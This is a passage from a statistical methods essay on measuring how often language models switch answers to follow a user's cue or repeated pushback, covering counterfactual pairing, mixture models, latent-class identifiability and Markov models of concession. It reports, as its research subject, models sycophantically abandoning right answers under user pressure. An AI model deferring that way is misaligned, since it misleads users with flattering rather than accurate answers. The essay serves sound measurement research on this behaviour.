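If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, an experimenter can pair the neutral and cued runs and count the switches. In the invented experiment with 100 questions, P0 was 10 percent and P1 was 31 percent, so the number of switches had to be between 21 and 31. Pairing the runs showed that it was 22.

At a positive temperature, answers vary from run to run, but repeated runs still help because we can calculate the limits for each question and then average them. Suppose the rates of 10 and 40 percent come from two equally common kinds of question. On the first kind, the model never chooses the cued option without the cue and chooses it 80 percent of the time with it. On the second, it chooses that option 20 percent of the time without the cue and never with it. Both limits are 80 percent for the first kind and zero for the second, so the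 switched share is exactly 40 percent. Using only the overall rates and assuming monotonicity would give 30 percent.

For most questions, though, a gap between the limits remains however many times the experimenter runs the model. Suppose repeated runs of one question give these percentages:

| Option | Neutral runs | Cued runs |
|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 20 |
| A (the cued option) | 20 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 40 |

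To find the share that switched, we need to know what each neutral run would have produced with the cue and the same random number, which depends on how the program draws answers. One program might pick a number from 0 to 100 and give each option a range, in the order B, A, C. Suppose A's range is 50 to 70 in a neutral run and 20 to 60 in a cued run. If each cued run reuses the number from its neutral run, 30 percent of runs switch to A (those between 20 and 50) and 10 percent switch from A to C (those between 60 and 70).

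*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method, called Gumbel-Max. It adds random noise to the logarithm of each option's probability, picks the option with the highest total, and reuses the same noise for the altered prompt. A run can then switch from its original answer only to an option whose probability grew by a larger factor than the original answer's did. The cue doubled A's probability and no other option gained as much, so no run leaves A and exactly 20 percent of runs switch to it.

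Both methods produce the percentages in the table, so separate runs cannot show whether 20 or 30 percent is correct, however many there are. Chatzi and colleagues make the same point about generated text: we cannot identify what a model would have written without specifying how the sampling program uses its randomness. Fixing the random seed is not enough if the two inputs differ in length, so they store the state of the random number generator at every step. Their guarantee covers only one word at a time. If a model reasons at length before answering, the neutral and cued replies soon diverge, and the final answer could still move away from the cued option.

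*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to infer the noise from text that a model has already produced. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that benchmark comparisons between models needed up to 75 percent fewer samples when the models shared the same noise. Neutral and cued runs could share noise in the same way, which should make the estimate of P1 − P0 more precise, although the way individual answers are paired would still be a matter of convention.

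Treating separate random draws as matched pairs can mislead. Huang and Zhang studied conversations in which a model had first given the less common of its two answers. When the user objected, most of the models tended to return to their more common one, almost regardless of what the user said. An experimenter who counted these changes as deference would mostly be counting returns to the model's own preference.

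### The two-class mixture

To estimate the following share, we need an assumption about how the model produces its answers in cued runs. The simplest is a mixture model with two latent classes. With probability λ the model follows the cue, giving the cued option whatever it would otherwise have said. With probability 1 − λ it answers as it would have in a neutral run, which yields the cued option with probability P0. Adding the two gives:

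P1 = λ + (1 − λ)P0

Subtracting P0 from both sides leaves P1 − P0 = λ(1 − P0), so

λ = (P1 − P0) ÷ (1 − P0)

With P0 at 10 percent and P1 at 40 percent, λ is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 33 percent. In 300 cued runs, the mixture implies these counts:

| How the model produced its answer | Would have given the cued option anyway | Would have answered differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue | 10 | 90 | 100 |
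| Answered independently | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The model gave the cued option 120 times, 100 times by following the cue and 20 times independently. It followed the cue in 83 percent of these answers, but the cue changed only 75 percent of them, because the model would have given 10 of the followed answers without it.

The formula assumes that when the model follows the cue, it always gives the cued option, that when it does not, it answers exactly as it would have without the cue, and that it follows the cue equally often whether or not it would have chosen that option anyway. The third assumption is the hardest to defend. For example, a model that follows the cue only when its own reasoning fails would violate it and would need a different formula.

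Without the third assumption, the followed answers could include anywhere from none to all of the 30 that would have matched anyway, so the following share could be anywhere from 30 to 40 percent, or in general from P1 − P0 to P1. This range is P0 wide, so the assumption matters little when the cue favours an option the model rarely picks, but a great deal when the cue is right. If a model chooses the right answer half the time on its own and 74 percent of the time when someone suggests it, the following share could be anything from 24 to 74 percent.

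In the earlier invented example, where the cue raised the number of matching answers from 40 to 58 in 100, the formula gives 18 ÷ 60, or 30 percent. This equals the true share only because the example assumes that the model follows the cue equally often whether or not it already agreed.

### The same formula in other fields

Researchers in several fields have arrived at this formula, usually to remove cases that would have happened anyway. The entomologist W. S. Abbott published it in 1925 for testing insecticides. If 10 percent of unsprayed insects die and 40 percent of sprayed ones do, the spray killed a third of the insects that would otherwise have lived.

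Tian and Pearl point out that, under monotonicity, their probability of sufficiency equals the "relative difference" in epidemiology and the "causal power" that the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed in 1997 to explain how people judge the strength of a cause. Causal power is the chance that a cause produces its effect when every other cause is absent. λ has a similar meaning, since a model that would never choose the cued option without the cue would choose it only by following the cue.

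Economists use the formula to measure persuasion. DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced a "persuasion rate" in 2007 to study how Fox News affected voting. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines it precisely as the share of people who act as the message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. The definition excludes people who would have acted anyway because persuading them would be "preaching to the converted". If the message dissuades no one, this rate equals (P1 − P0) ÷ (1 − P0).

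Much of Jun and Lee's work deals with experiments in which researchers cannot control who receives the message. For example, a researcher can give people a newspaper subscription but cannot make them read the paper, and the people who do read it may be unusual. Applying the formula to everyone offered the subscription then gives only a lower limit on the persuasion rate. Prompting experiments mostly avoid this problem because the experimenter knows that the model received the cue in its prompt.

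The persuasion rate still isn't the following share, even though the arithmetic is the same. It describes only people who needed persuading. To turn it into a share of all answers, we must assume that the model follows the cue just as often when it already agrees, which is the third assumption of the mixture. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) distinguishes this "forward" rate from a "backward" one, which is the share of people giving the desired response who did so because of the message. For P0 of 10 percent and P1 of 40 percent, the quantities compare as follows, assuming monotonicity:

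| Share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All answers that the cue switched | 0.40 − 0.10 | 30% |
| Answers that the cue switched, among those that would have been different without it (forward persuasion rate, probability of sufficiency) | 0.30 ÷ 0.90 | 33% |
| Matching answers that the cue switched (backward persuasion rate, probability of necessity) | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 | 75% |
| Matching answers that followed the cue, under the mixture | 0.333 ÷ 0.40 | 83% |

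### A training method that assumes the mixture

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the same mixture to analyse a way of training models to be less sycophantic. The training reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose organisers cannot check the answers. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the respondents predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues treat 64 replies from one model to the same question as the respondents.

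They call their assumption about deference "sycophancy separability". Each reply gives either the model's own belief or the user's view, and it gives the user's view with probability λ. Whether a reply does so is unrelated to what the model believes and to what the other replies do. If the model would otherwise choose option k with probability w(k), then its probability of choosing the user's option v is

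λ + (1 − λ)w(v)

and its probability of choosing any other option is (1 − λ)w(k). The first expression is the two-class mixture, with w(v) in place of P0. The value of λ can differ from one question to the next.

Under this assumption, Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group containing both kinds of reply, replies that follow the user receive a lower reward than honest ones on average over many questions. On a particular question, following the user can still bring a higher reward. They do not prove that training with the reward lowers λ.

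They also use a stand-in instead of estimating λ. They ask each of 100 true-or-false test questions with and without a user's statement and count how often the answer changes. After training, this score fell from 23 to 4 percent for their main model, which has 3 billion parameters, and its accuracy with the statement present rose from 80 to 93 percent. The training evidently made the model steadier, but 23 percent is not an estimate of λ, because the score leaves out replies that followed the user but would have agreed anyway, and it includes changes away from the user's view.

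Some answers probably changed from wrong to right. Accuracy without the statement cannot have been above 100 percent, so the statement lowered it by at most 20 points. If 23 answers changed, at least two must have gone from wrong to right. In all six examples that Mytsyk and colleagues print from this test, the user favours the wrong answer. The score can also fall for a reason unrelated to honesty. In one run with a different version of the reward, the model ended up giving the same answer to nearly everything, so it hardly ever changed its answer, and its accuracy was close to 50 percent.

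Mytsyk and colleagues support separability by pointing to replies in which the reasoning supports one conclusion but the last line gives the opposite answer. Such replies suggest that following the user can be a separate step. They cannot show whether the model takes that step equally often when it already agrees with the user, because following the user would not visibly change the reply in those cases.

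The assumption is hard to test with true-or-false questions, which have only one option besides the user's. With three or more options, the mixture implies that the cue multiplies the probability of every option except the user's by the same factor, 1 − λ. In the example with options A, B and C, the cue lowered B from 50 to 20 percent but raised C from 30 to 40 percent, so no value of λ fits. Anyone who can run a question many times could check whether the probabilities change by the same factor.

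### Testing a constant λ on right and wrong cues

If models followed cues at one fixed rate, right and wrong cues should give the same λ. Ravikiran and Vohra's audit allows a rough check, because they told the same models that most people, or an expert, had chosen a particular option, which was right on some runs and wrong on others. They did not estimate λ, so the calculation below applies the mixture to their published accuracies, pooled over all four models.

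With the neutral filler sentence, the models answered 49.9 percent of questions correctly. When the cue favours a wrong option, the mixture implies that only answers that do not follow it can be right:

accuracy with a wrong cue = (1 − λ) × 49.9%

When the majority favoured a wrong option, accuracy was 44.6 percent, so λ is 1 − 44.6 ÷ 49.9, or 10.6 percent. When the majority favoured the right option, accuracy was 73.8 percent, so λ is (73.8 − 49.9) ÷ (100 − 49.9), or 47.7 percent. Because these two values differ, a single constant λ cannot produce both accuracies.

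A natural explanation is that λ varies between questions. The estimate from wrong cues counts right answers that the models changed to wrong ones, so it gives the most weight to questions they usually get right. The estimate from right cues counts wrong answers that they corrected, so it gives the most weight to questions they usually get wrong. If models follow cues more when they are unsure, the estimate from right cues should be higher.

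λ may also vary between stories within one model. The opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 by 91.7 points on Huang and Zhang's most evenly split moral stories, but by only 17.5 points on stories where 21 earlier draws had all agreed. Since λ is the effect divided by 1 − P0, it can't be smaller than the effect. It would therefore have to be at least 91.7 percent on the evenly split stories, but could be as low as about 17.5 percent where the draws had agreed.

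If λ varies by question but does not depend on which option the cue favours, its average is still easy to find. For a question that the model would answer correctly with probability a,

accuracy with a right cue = λ + (1 − λ)a

accuracy with a wrong cue = (1 − λ)a

The difference is λ, whatever the value of a. Averaging over all questions, the mean λ is therefore the difference between the two cued accuracies, 73.8 − 44.6 = 29.2 percent for the majority cue. This method needs no neutral runs, and it works even if λ is higher on harder questions. The same calculations for both cues give:

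| Percentage | Majority cue | Expert cue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a wrong cue | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| Accuracy with a right cue | 73.8 | 84.9 |
| λ from wrong cues, if constant | 10.6 | 39.9 |
| λ from right cues, if constant | 47.7 | 69.9 |
| Average λ, if it varies only by question | 29.2 | 54.9 |
| Models chose the wrong cued option | 25.6 | 52.4 |

The last row is inconsistent with even this more flexible version. A model that follows a wrong cue chooses the cued option, so if models followed the majority on 29.2 percent of questions on average, they should have chosen the cued option at least that often when it was wrong. They chose it 25.6 percent of the time. For the expert cue, the rate should have been at least 54.9 percent but was 52.4 percent. The models must therefore have followed the cue more often when it favoured the right option.

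The share of wrong answers that each cue drew away shows this more directly. Suppose each question had ten options. With the filler, 50.1 percent of answers were wrong, and about a ninth of those would have fallen on the randomly chosen cued option, leaving 44.5 percent of all answers on other wrong options. With the wrong majority cue, only 29.8 percent were on those other options, so the cue drew away about 33 percent of the answers there. The right majority cue drew away 47.7 percent of wrong answers. The models left a wrong answer more readily for the right one than for another wrong one, perhaps because the right one looked more plausible once someone had mentioned it.

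The averages pool four models that responded very differently to the same cues, so the 29.2 percent figure doesn't describe any one of them. The accuracies exclude unusable answers, which made up 5.4 percent of filler runs and between 1.6 and 2.7 percent of these cued runs. Counting those answers as wrong lowers the estimate based on wrong majority cues from 10.6 to about 8 percent but hardly changes the others.

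Chance could account for part of the shortfall in the table's last row. Ravikiran and Vohra's published intervals for switching are about three times as wide as 5,000 questions per model would normally produce, so the data may be less precise than the audit's size suggests. But the gap between 10.6 and 47.7 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

Seo and colleagues' experiment provides a second check on a different set of models. If λ were constant, a user's wrong suggestion would cost the models the same share of their right answers as a right suggestion would correct of their wrong ones. In fact they lost 19.5 percent and corrected 52.8 percent. Seo and colleagues also graded each question by how many of three reference models could answer it, which shows where the two rates separate:

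| Reference models that answered correctly | Science: right answers lost (%) | Science: wrong answers corrected (%) | Geography: right answers lost (%) | Geography: wrong answers corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 43.3 |
| One | 35.2 | 54.3 | 32.0 | 57.7 |
| Two | 25.3 | 58.0 | 23.4 | 61.9 |
| All three | 10.9 | 51.6 | 10.7 | 63.7 |

On the hardest geography questions, the models followed right and wrong suggestions at almost the same rate, as the mixture with a single λ implies. On the easiest, they followed right suggestions about six times as often as wrong ones. A model that knows almost nothing about a question has no basis for telling a right suggestion from a wrong one. On an easier question, it may know too little to produce the right answer but enough to recognise it.

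This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the answers that went from right to wrong and those that went from wrong to right come from different questions, even within one level of difficulty. The models also corrected 9.6 percent of their wrong answers after the user suggested a wrong answer. Neither class in the mixture accounts for these corrections under greedy decoding, since a deferred answer would match the user's wrong suggestion and an independent one would repeat the original mistake.

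## Identifying hidden classes from repeated answers

So far, every estimate of the following share has compared cued runs with something else, usually neutral runs. Latent-class methods can sometimes avoid that comparison, but they then need several answers to each question, and the groups they find may be unrelated to deference.

### One answer per question

Suppose a model gives the cued option at a high rate, a, on some questions and at a low rate, b, on the rest. If the high-rate questions make up a share π of the total, an experimenter who asks each question once with a cue will observe

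P1 = πa + (1 − π)b

This is one equation with three unknowns. A P1 of 34 percent could mean that the model gives the cued option 90 percent of the time on 30 percent of questions and 10 percent of the time on the others. It could also mean that the model always gives it on 34 percent of questions and never on the others, or that it gives it 34 percent of the time on every question. Asking more questions makes the estimate of P1 more precise but does not help determine which of these is true.

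Epidemiologists have the same equation when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. There π is the share of people who are ill, a is the chance that an ill person tests positive, and b is the chance that a healthy person does. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that the share of positive tests is a single piece of information about three quantities. If a and b are known from elsewhere, then

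π = (P1 − b) ÷ (a − b)

The two-class formula for λ has this form, with a assumed to be 1 and b measured in neutral runs. An error in either rate carries into the estimate. Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population tested, and that wrong rates can produce a share below zero or above one. Similarly, a rate measured on trivia questions may not hold for medical ones.

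### Three answers per question

Suppose the experimenter runs each cued question three times at a positive temperature, with fresh random numbers each time. The table compares two models that both give the cued option 34 percent of the time.

| Runs giving the cued option | Rates of 90% on 30% of questions and 10% on the rest | Rate of 34% on every question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% of questions | 28.7% of questions |
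| One | 17.8% | 44.4% |
| Two | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| All three | 21.9% | 3.9% |

The patterns are easy to tell apart, and the left-hand one contains enough information to recover both rates and the share. The calculation uses three averages, or *moments*. The chance that one run gives the cued option is m1 = 0.34, the chance that two runs of the same question both do is m2 = 0.250, and the chance that all three do is m3 = 0.2194. In terms of the unknowns:

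m1 = πa + (1 − π)b

m2 = πa² + (1 − π)b²

m3 = πa³ + (1 − π)b³

Some algebra gives the sum and the product of the two rates:

a + b = (m3 − m1 × m2) ÷ (m2 − m1²) = 0.1344 ÷ 0.1344 = 1

ab = (a + b) × m1 − m2 = 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09

Only 0.9 and 0.1 have a sum of 1 and a product of 0.09. The share is then (0.34 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or 30 percent.

Two runs per question would not have been enough. With only m1 and m2, the share of questions on which the model defers could be anywhere from 24 to 46 percent. At the low end, the model would always choose the cued option on those questions and choose it 14 percent of the time on the rest. At the high end, it would choose the cued option 74 percent of the time on those questions and never on the rest.

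Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that 2K − 1 answers per question are enough to identify any mixture of K classes, provided all the answers to a question come from the same class and are independent within it. That means three answers for two classes, five for three and seven for four. They also proved that 2K − 2 answers are not always enough. The guarantee rules out only other mixtures with K classes or fewer, so a mixture with more classes might fit the same data equally well.

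Recording which option the model chose, not only whether it chose the cued one, can reduce the number of runs needed. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) showed in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* that fewer answers suffice if the classes distribute their answers over the options differently enough. For example, three classes need three answers instead of five if no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the other two.

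### Different indicators and different sets of questions

The three observations could be repeats of the same run or three different indicators, such as whether the answer matches the cue, whether the reply mentions the cue, and whether the model keeps its answer when asked to check it. Joseph Kruskal proved the central theorem about such data in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes used it in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2009) to determine which latent-class models can be identified.

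Kruskal's condition for r classes and three conditionally independent indicators is

I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2

For each indicator, I is the largest number such that every set of I classes has linearly independent distributions on that indicator. With two classes, the condition requires the three values of I to sum to at least 6. No I can exceed 2, so all three indicators must have different distributions in the two classes. A table of only two indicators never has a unique solution without further assumptions.

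A model can have at least as many free frequencies as unknowns and still not be identified. With two classes and three yes-or-no indicators, the counts match. There are eight possible answer patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100 percent, so seven are free, and there are seven unknowns (the share and two rates per indicator). But Allman and colleagues describe a model with three classes and four yes-or-no indicators that has 15 free frequencies, 14 unknowns and infinitely many solutions. They proved that five yes-or-no indicators are enough for three or four classes, except at combinations of values that a random choice would almost never produce.

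One of these exceptions occurs when two classes behave identically, because their shares can then take any values that add up to the same total. A model that ignores cues has no separate class of questions on which it follows them, so a two-class analysis of its answers might give almost any share for that class.

Two indicators can be enough to identify the hidden classes if there is a second set of questions. Hui and Walter proved this in 1980 for two medical tests given to two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than in the other, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests are conditionally independent given whether the animal is infected.

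For a language model, the two tests could be two cued runs and the two populations could be two sets of questions. Suppose the high-rate class makes up 30 percent of one set and 60 percent of the other, with rates of 90 and 10 percent in both. The overall rates are then 34 and 58 percent, and both runs give the cued option on 25 and 49 percent of questions. Since m2 = (a + b) × m1 − ab in each set, subtracting one equation from the other gives

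a + b = (0.49 − 0.25) ÷ (0.58 − 0.34) = 1

and the rest follows as before. The method fails when the two shares are close, because the calculation then divides by a tiny number. If the second set's share were 32 percent, overstating its m2 by half a percentage point would give a rate of 114 percent for the high-rate class. With a share of 60 percent, the same error would give a rate of 91 percent.

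Using easy and hard questions as the two sets requires that hard questions belong to the high-rate class more often, while the rates within each class stay the same. Models switch more on hard questions, but if this happens because difficulty raises the rate within a class, the second assumption fails.

### Item classes and answer classes

The theorems about repeated answers depend on each item (a question together with its cue) staying in the same class across runs. In the 90-and-10 example, the classes are *item classes* because they meet this condition. The two-class mixture behind λ instead describes *answer classes*, because each answer either follows the cue or does not, and the next answer to the same item may differ.

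Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each answer follows the cue by an independent draw. Under that assumption, repeated cued runs reveal only the overall rate at which answers match the user's option. Suppose that their 64 replies to one question gave the user's option 34 percent of the time. The model might never choose that option by itself and follow the user 34 percent of the time, or it might never follow the user and choose the option by itself 34 percent of the time. Both explanations predict the same number of matches, however many replies are collected. If the rate were the same for every question, three runs of each question would produce the right-hand column of the earlier table, whatever the value of λ. Redrawing the class for every answer makes each answer its own group, and *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) notes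 that groups of one observation give the ordinary mixture problem.

Item classes are easier to recover but harder to interpret. On the 30 percent of questions with a 90 percent rate, the cue might sway the model, or it might favour a common mistake that the model would make 90 percent of the time anyway. The cued runs would look the same in both cases, with a class share of 30 percent, but neutral runs would distinguish them. If the neutral rate were 10 percent on all questions, the formula for λ would give (0.9 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or 89 percent, on the high-rate questions and zero on the rest, which averages 27 percent. If the neutral rate were instead 90 percent on the high-rate questions, λ would be zero on all questions.

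This problem arises in experiments where models are made to defend an answer. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), researchers planted a verdict in the assistant's earlier reply, then had the user either push back or say something neutral. At the end of the first stage of its training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the planted verdict 46 percent of the time after the neutral remark. Some verdicts were much easier to dislodge than others. Two versions of a model may therefore appear to give way to pressure on the same items only because both abandon those verdicts without any pressure.

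Some evidence suggests that item classes fit language models better. Hu and Qu looked at cases where six small models abandoned a right answer, and recorded the probability that the models gave to the new one. It exceeded 90 percent in 77.1 percent of cases, although the option that the prompt favoured had started with an average of only 6 percent. If the models had followed the cue on, say, 60 percent of draws for every question, the new answers would have had probabilities nearer 60 percent. So the models seem to follow the cue on almost every draw for some questions. But the prompts asserted the wrong answer repeatedly, and the figures cover only questions where the models changed their answer. A single mild cue might well produce more intermediate rates.

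The models' initial confidence was also a poor predictor of which answers they would change. Given one question whose answer changed and one whose answer did not, using confidence to pick the one that changed would be correct about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An experimenter therefore has to run the questions with the cue to find out which belong to the high-rate class.

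A class model is less necessary when every item has many neutral and cued runs. The experimenter can measure both rates for each item, use the formula to calculate λ for that item, and average the results across items. This still relies on the formula's assumptions, but it doesn't require choosing the number of classes.

### Unlabelled and overlapping classes

The moment calculation returns two rates and a share but does not identify which class is which. Swapping the labels gives the same predictions, which statisticians call *label switching*. This is harmless in the example because the high-rate class is obvious, but it can cause mistakes with other indicators. If a model mentions the user's opinion mainly just before rejecting it, an analyst who assumes that mentions are a sign of following would label the classes the wrong way round, and the fit would be just as good.

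Classes with similar rates are a more common difficulty, because their shares can be identifiable in theory but impossible to estimate accurately in any realistic experiment. Suppose the model gives the cued option 40 percent of the time on 40 percent of questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest. The overall rate is again 34 percent, and m2 is 11.8 percent. If the experimenter measured m2 as 11.9 percent and got the other two moments exactly right, the estimated share would jump from 40 to 96 percent. That 0.1-point error is about half of what chance would typically produce even with 10,000 questions. In the 90-and-10 example, the same error would change the estimated share only from 30.0 to 30.6 percent.

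*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives rough thresholds for a related task, in which a language model repeatedly judges whether an item belongs in a category. The thresholds apply to the rate of positive judgements for items that belong minus the rate for items that don't. Classification of individual items becomes markedly less accurate when this gap is below about 0.5, and unreliable when it is below about 0.2. If the gap is zero or negative, a statistical model fitted without any known cases puts the items in the wrong order. When the gap is small, checking a small sample by hand improves the estimated share of items in the category, but not the classification of individual items.

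### When runs share more than their class

All these results require answers to be conditionally independent, meaning that once we know an item's class, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Runs with different random seeds are independent given the exact prompt, but not necessarily given the class, because items within a class can differ. For example, if some "low-rate" items have a rate of zero and others 34 percent, a cued answer on one run makes another more likely on the next.

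Allowing the rate to vary within a class can change the estimated share considerably, as an invented alternative to the 90-and-10 model shows. Suppose the model always follows the cue on 20.4 percent of questions and never defers on the rest. In 40.1 percent of all questions, the cued option is one it would choose 34 percent of the time without the cue, and in the remaining 39.5 percent it is one the model never chooses. Three runs per question would give the same percentages as before: 51.1, 17.8, 9.2 and 21.9. An analyst who assumed two classes with independent answers would report a share of 30 percent, while one who allowed the rate to vary within the second class could report 20.4 percent, and both would fit the data equally well.

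Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, demonstrated this problem for medical tests. Assuming the wrong kind of dependence can bias the estimates of both test accuracy and prevalence. With few tests, models with different kinds of dependence can fit about equally well, so the mistake may not show up in the usual measures of fit.

Language models are easier to test repeatedly than patients. A fourth run would distinguish the two invented models, since exactly two of the four answers would match the cue on 4.9 percent of questions under the 90-and-10 model and on 12.1 percent under the alternative. With enough runs, an experimenter can measure the rate for every question instead of guessing how the rates vary within a class. However, even a perfect list of cued rates does not show which of them are due to the cue.

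Repeated answers also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. In the classification task, conditional independence failed for every model and every prompt tested. On a balanced set of items, ten ratings of an item carried as much information as one or two independent ratings. By the usual formula for correlated data, that implies a correlation of at least 0.44 between ratings of the same item within a class. A statistical model that ignored this correlation gave error rates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* accounts for the correlation with a beta-binomial model, which gives each item within a class its own rate and adds one parameter for how much those rates vary.

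Each paraphrase of the cue may have its own effect, so the answers are better treated as separate indicators than as repeats. Two paraphrases may also share an influential feature, such as the verb "guessed", which would make their answers more alike than the class alone explains. Lewis and Torgerson describe how to add a term for such a link between two tests, but each added term uses up one of the observed frequencies, and the analyst has to know which tests are linked. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding this beforehand from knowledge of how the tests work, but this is hard when nobody knows why one phrasing sways a model more than another.

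Using several models instead of one does not remove the dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items and compared the accuracy of their majority vote with simulations in which the models made errors independently, allowing for some items being harder for every model. The nine judges were worth about two independent votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes no assumption about how the errors of different models are related, because the models share training data and are sometimes trained on one another's output. Without conditional independence, repeated judgements determine only a range for the share.

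### Hidden states over successive trials

So far we have assumed that each item stays in its class. But people under social pressure may change during an experiment, and in 1958 the sociologist Bernard Cohen modeled this for a 35-trial version of Asch's line-matching task. *Absorbing Markov Chains* (2009) describes his approach. Most subjects wavered at first between the right answer and the group's answer, then settled on one for good. A process with fixed probabilities of moving between two answers could produce the wavering but not the settling.

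Cohen therefore assumed four hidden states. Temporary nonconformists and permanent nonconformists both give the right answer, and temporary conformists and permanent conformists both give the group's. Nobody leaves a permanent state. From the data, he estimated these chances of moving from one trial to the next:

| State on this trial | Permanent nonconformist next | Temporary nonconformist next | Temporary conformist next | Permanent conformist next |
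|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary nonconformist | 6% | 63% | 31% | 0% |
| Temporary conformist | 0% | 46% | 49% | 5% |

Under these estimates, someone who starts as a temporary nonconformist has a 66 percent chance of becoming permanently independent and otherwise becomes a permanent conformist. Settling takes about 18 trials on average. Someone who starts as a temporary conformist still has a 60 percent chance of becoming permanently independent, so a single early answer is weak evidence of the final state.

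Cohen's model is a *hidden Markov model*, in which the next hidden state depends only on the current one. Allman and colleagues show that seven consecutive answers generally identify such a model when it has four hidden states and two possible answers. Their result does not directly cover Cohen's version. It assumes that the mix of states has already stabilised, but his subjects start in the temporary states. It also excludes some special parameter values, and in his model there are two pairs of states whose members always give the same answer. The main evidence for the permanent states is the long unbroken runs of the same answer at the end. A short run would not be enough, since a temporary nonconformist has a 25 percent chance (0.63³) of staying in that state for three more trials.

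Most conversations used to test language models are short. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and the user then pushed a particular answer three times. In 2,453 of 18,631 conversations, a model that had not given this answer at the start gave it at the end. In 84.0 percent of those 2,453 conversations, the model first gave the answer after the first push, compared with 9.3 percent after the second and 6.6 percent after the third.

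One constant concession rate cannot produce this pattern. The rate would have to be 4.6 percent per push to reach 2,453 concessions in three pushes, and the concessions would be spread almost evenly across them. Adding a class of conversations in which the model never concedes improves the fit, but not enough, because the number of concessions must still fall by the same proportion with each push. The table compares these models with two that fit exactly.

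| Model | First push (%) | Second push (%) | Third push (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 84.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| The same rate of 4.6% in every conversation | 34.9 | 33.3 | 31.8 |
| Some conversations never concede, others at a rate of about 80% | 80.7 | 16.1 | 3.2 |
| 10.6% of conversations concede at a rate of 96.5%, the rest at 1.0% | 84.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| All conversations concede at 11.1%, then 1.4%, then 1.0% | 84.0 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

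The rates for the two stable classes come from the same moment formulas as before, applied to the share of conversations in which the language model has not yet given in after each push. The class model has three unknowns and three numbers to match, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the classes exist. The model in the last row fits just as well without any classes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model of this second kind for agents that choose at each step whether to act or wait. Each step has its own baseline rate, and the agent's characteristics add to or subtract from it.

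The rate might fall even without stable classes, because only the first push introduces a new answer and the later ones mostly repeat it. A model that has resisted once also has its own refusal in the conversation, which may make another refusal more likely. The wording of the pushes probably didn't cause the fall, because each push was more direct than the last, which if anything should have raised the later rates.

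Any stable classes may also just be kinds of question. The models adopted the user's answer in 1.3 percent of conversations about well-established facts and 77.0 percent of those about personal choices, so pooling the two would make some concessions come early even if the rate of conceding stayed constant from push to push within each kind. But pooling cannot fully explain the early concessions, because among personal choices alone, at least 92 percent of each model's concessions began at the first push. With a constant rate, only about 83 percent would begin there even for the most compliant model, which conceded in 99.5 percent of these conversations.

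The calculations in the table treat concessions as permanent, but models often withdrew them. Counting every conversation in which a model conceded at any point raises the total from 13.2 to 16.5 percent. When the user's mood changed partway through, GPT-5.6 Luna withdrew more than half of its earlier concessions by the last turn. Leaving out withdrawn concessions probably makes models seem to give way later than they do, because a model has two more turns to withdraw a concession made after the first push and none to withdraw one made after the third.

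*Jagged Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to defend yes-or-no verdicts over ten turns, with changes that "tend to fire on turn 1 or never". At most levels of pressure, the models changed yes-or-no verdicts on the first turn 1.5 to 3.5 times as often as they changed ratings on a graded scale, so forcing a choice between two answers may account for part of the apparent class of compliant items.

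Rerunning the same conversations would help separate the explanations. If there are stable item classes, a model should concede on largely the same items every time. If its own refusals make it less likely to concede, deleting them from the conversation before the next push should raise the concession rate again. An experimenter could also start with the wording of the third push, to see whether it produces more concessions when the model has not yet seen the user's answer.

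## Process models of reasoning, following and guessing

A structural model puts the steps behind an answer in order. It can therefore describe a language model that works out what it can and uses the cue only when it gets stuck, which the two-class mixture can't.

### Processing trees and decision rules

The psychologists William Batchelder and David Riefer developed models of this kind in the 1980s to study memory. In one of their tasks, people study a list containing pairs of related words, such as "chair" and "table", and then recall as many words as they can. Someone who fails to recall a pair may never have stored it as a unit, or may have stored it and been unable to retrieve it. The number of words recalled doesn't distinguish these failures, so Batchelder and Riefer also counted how often people recalled the two words of a pair one after the other.

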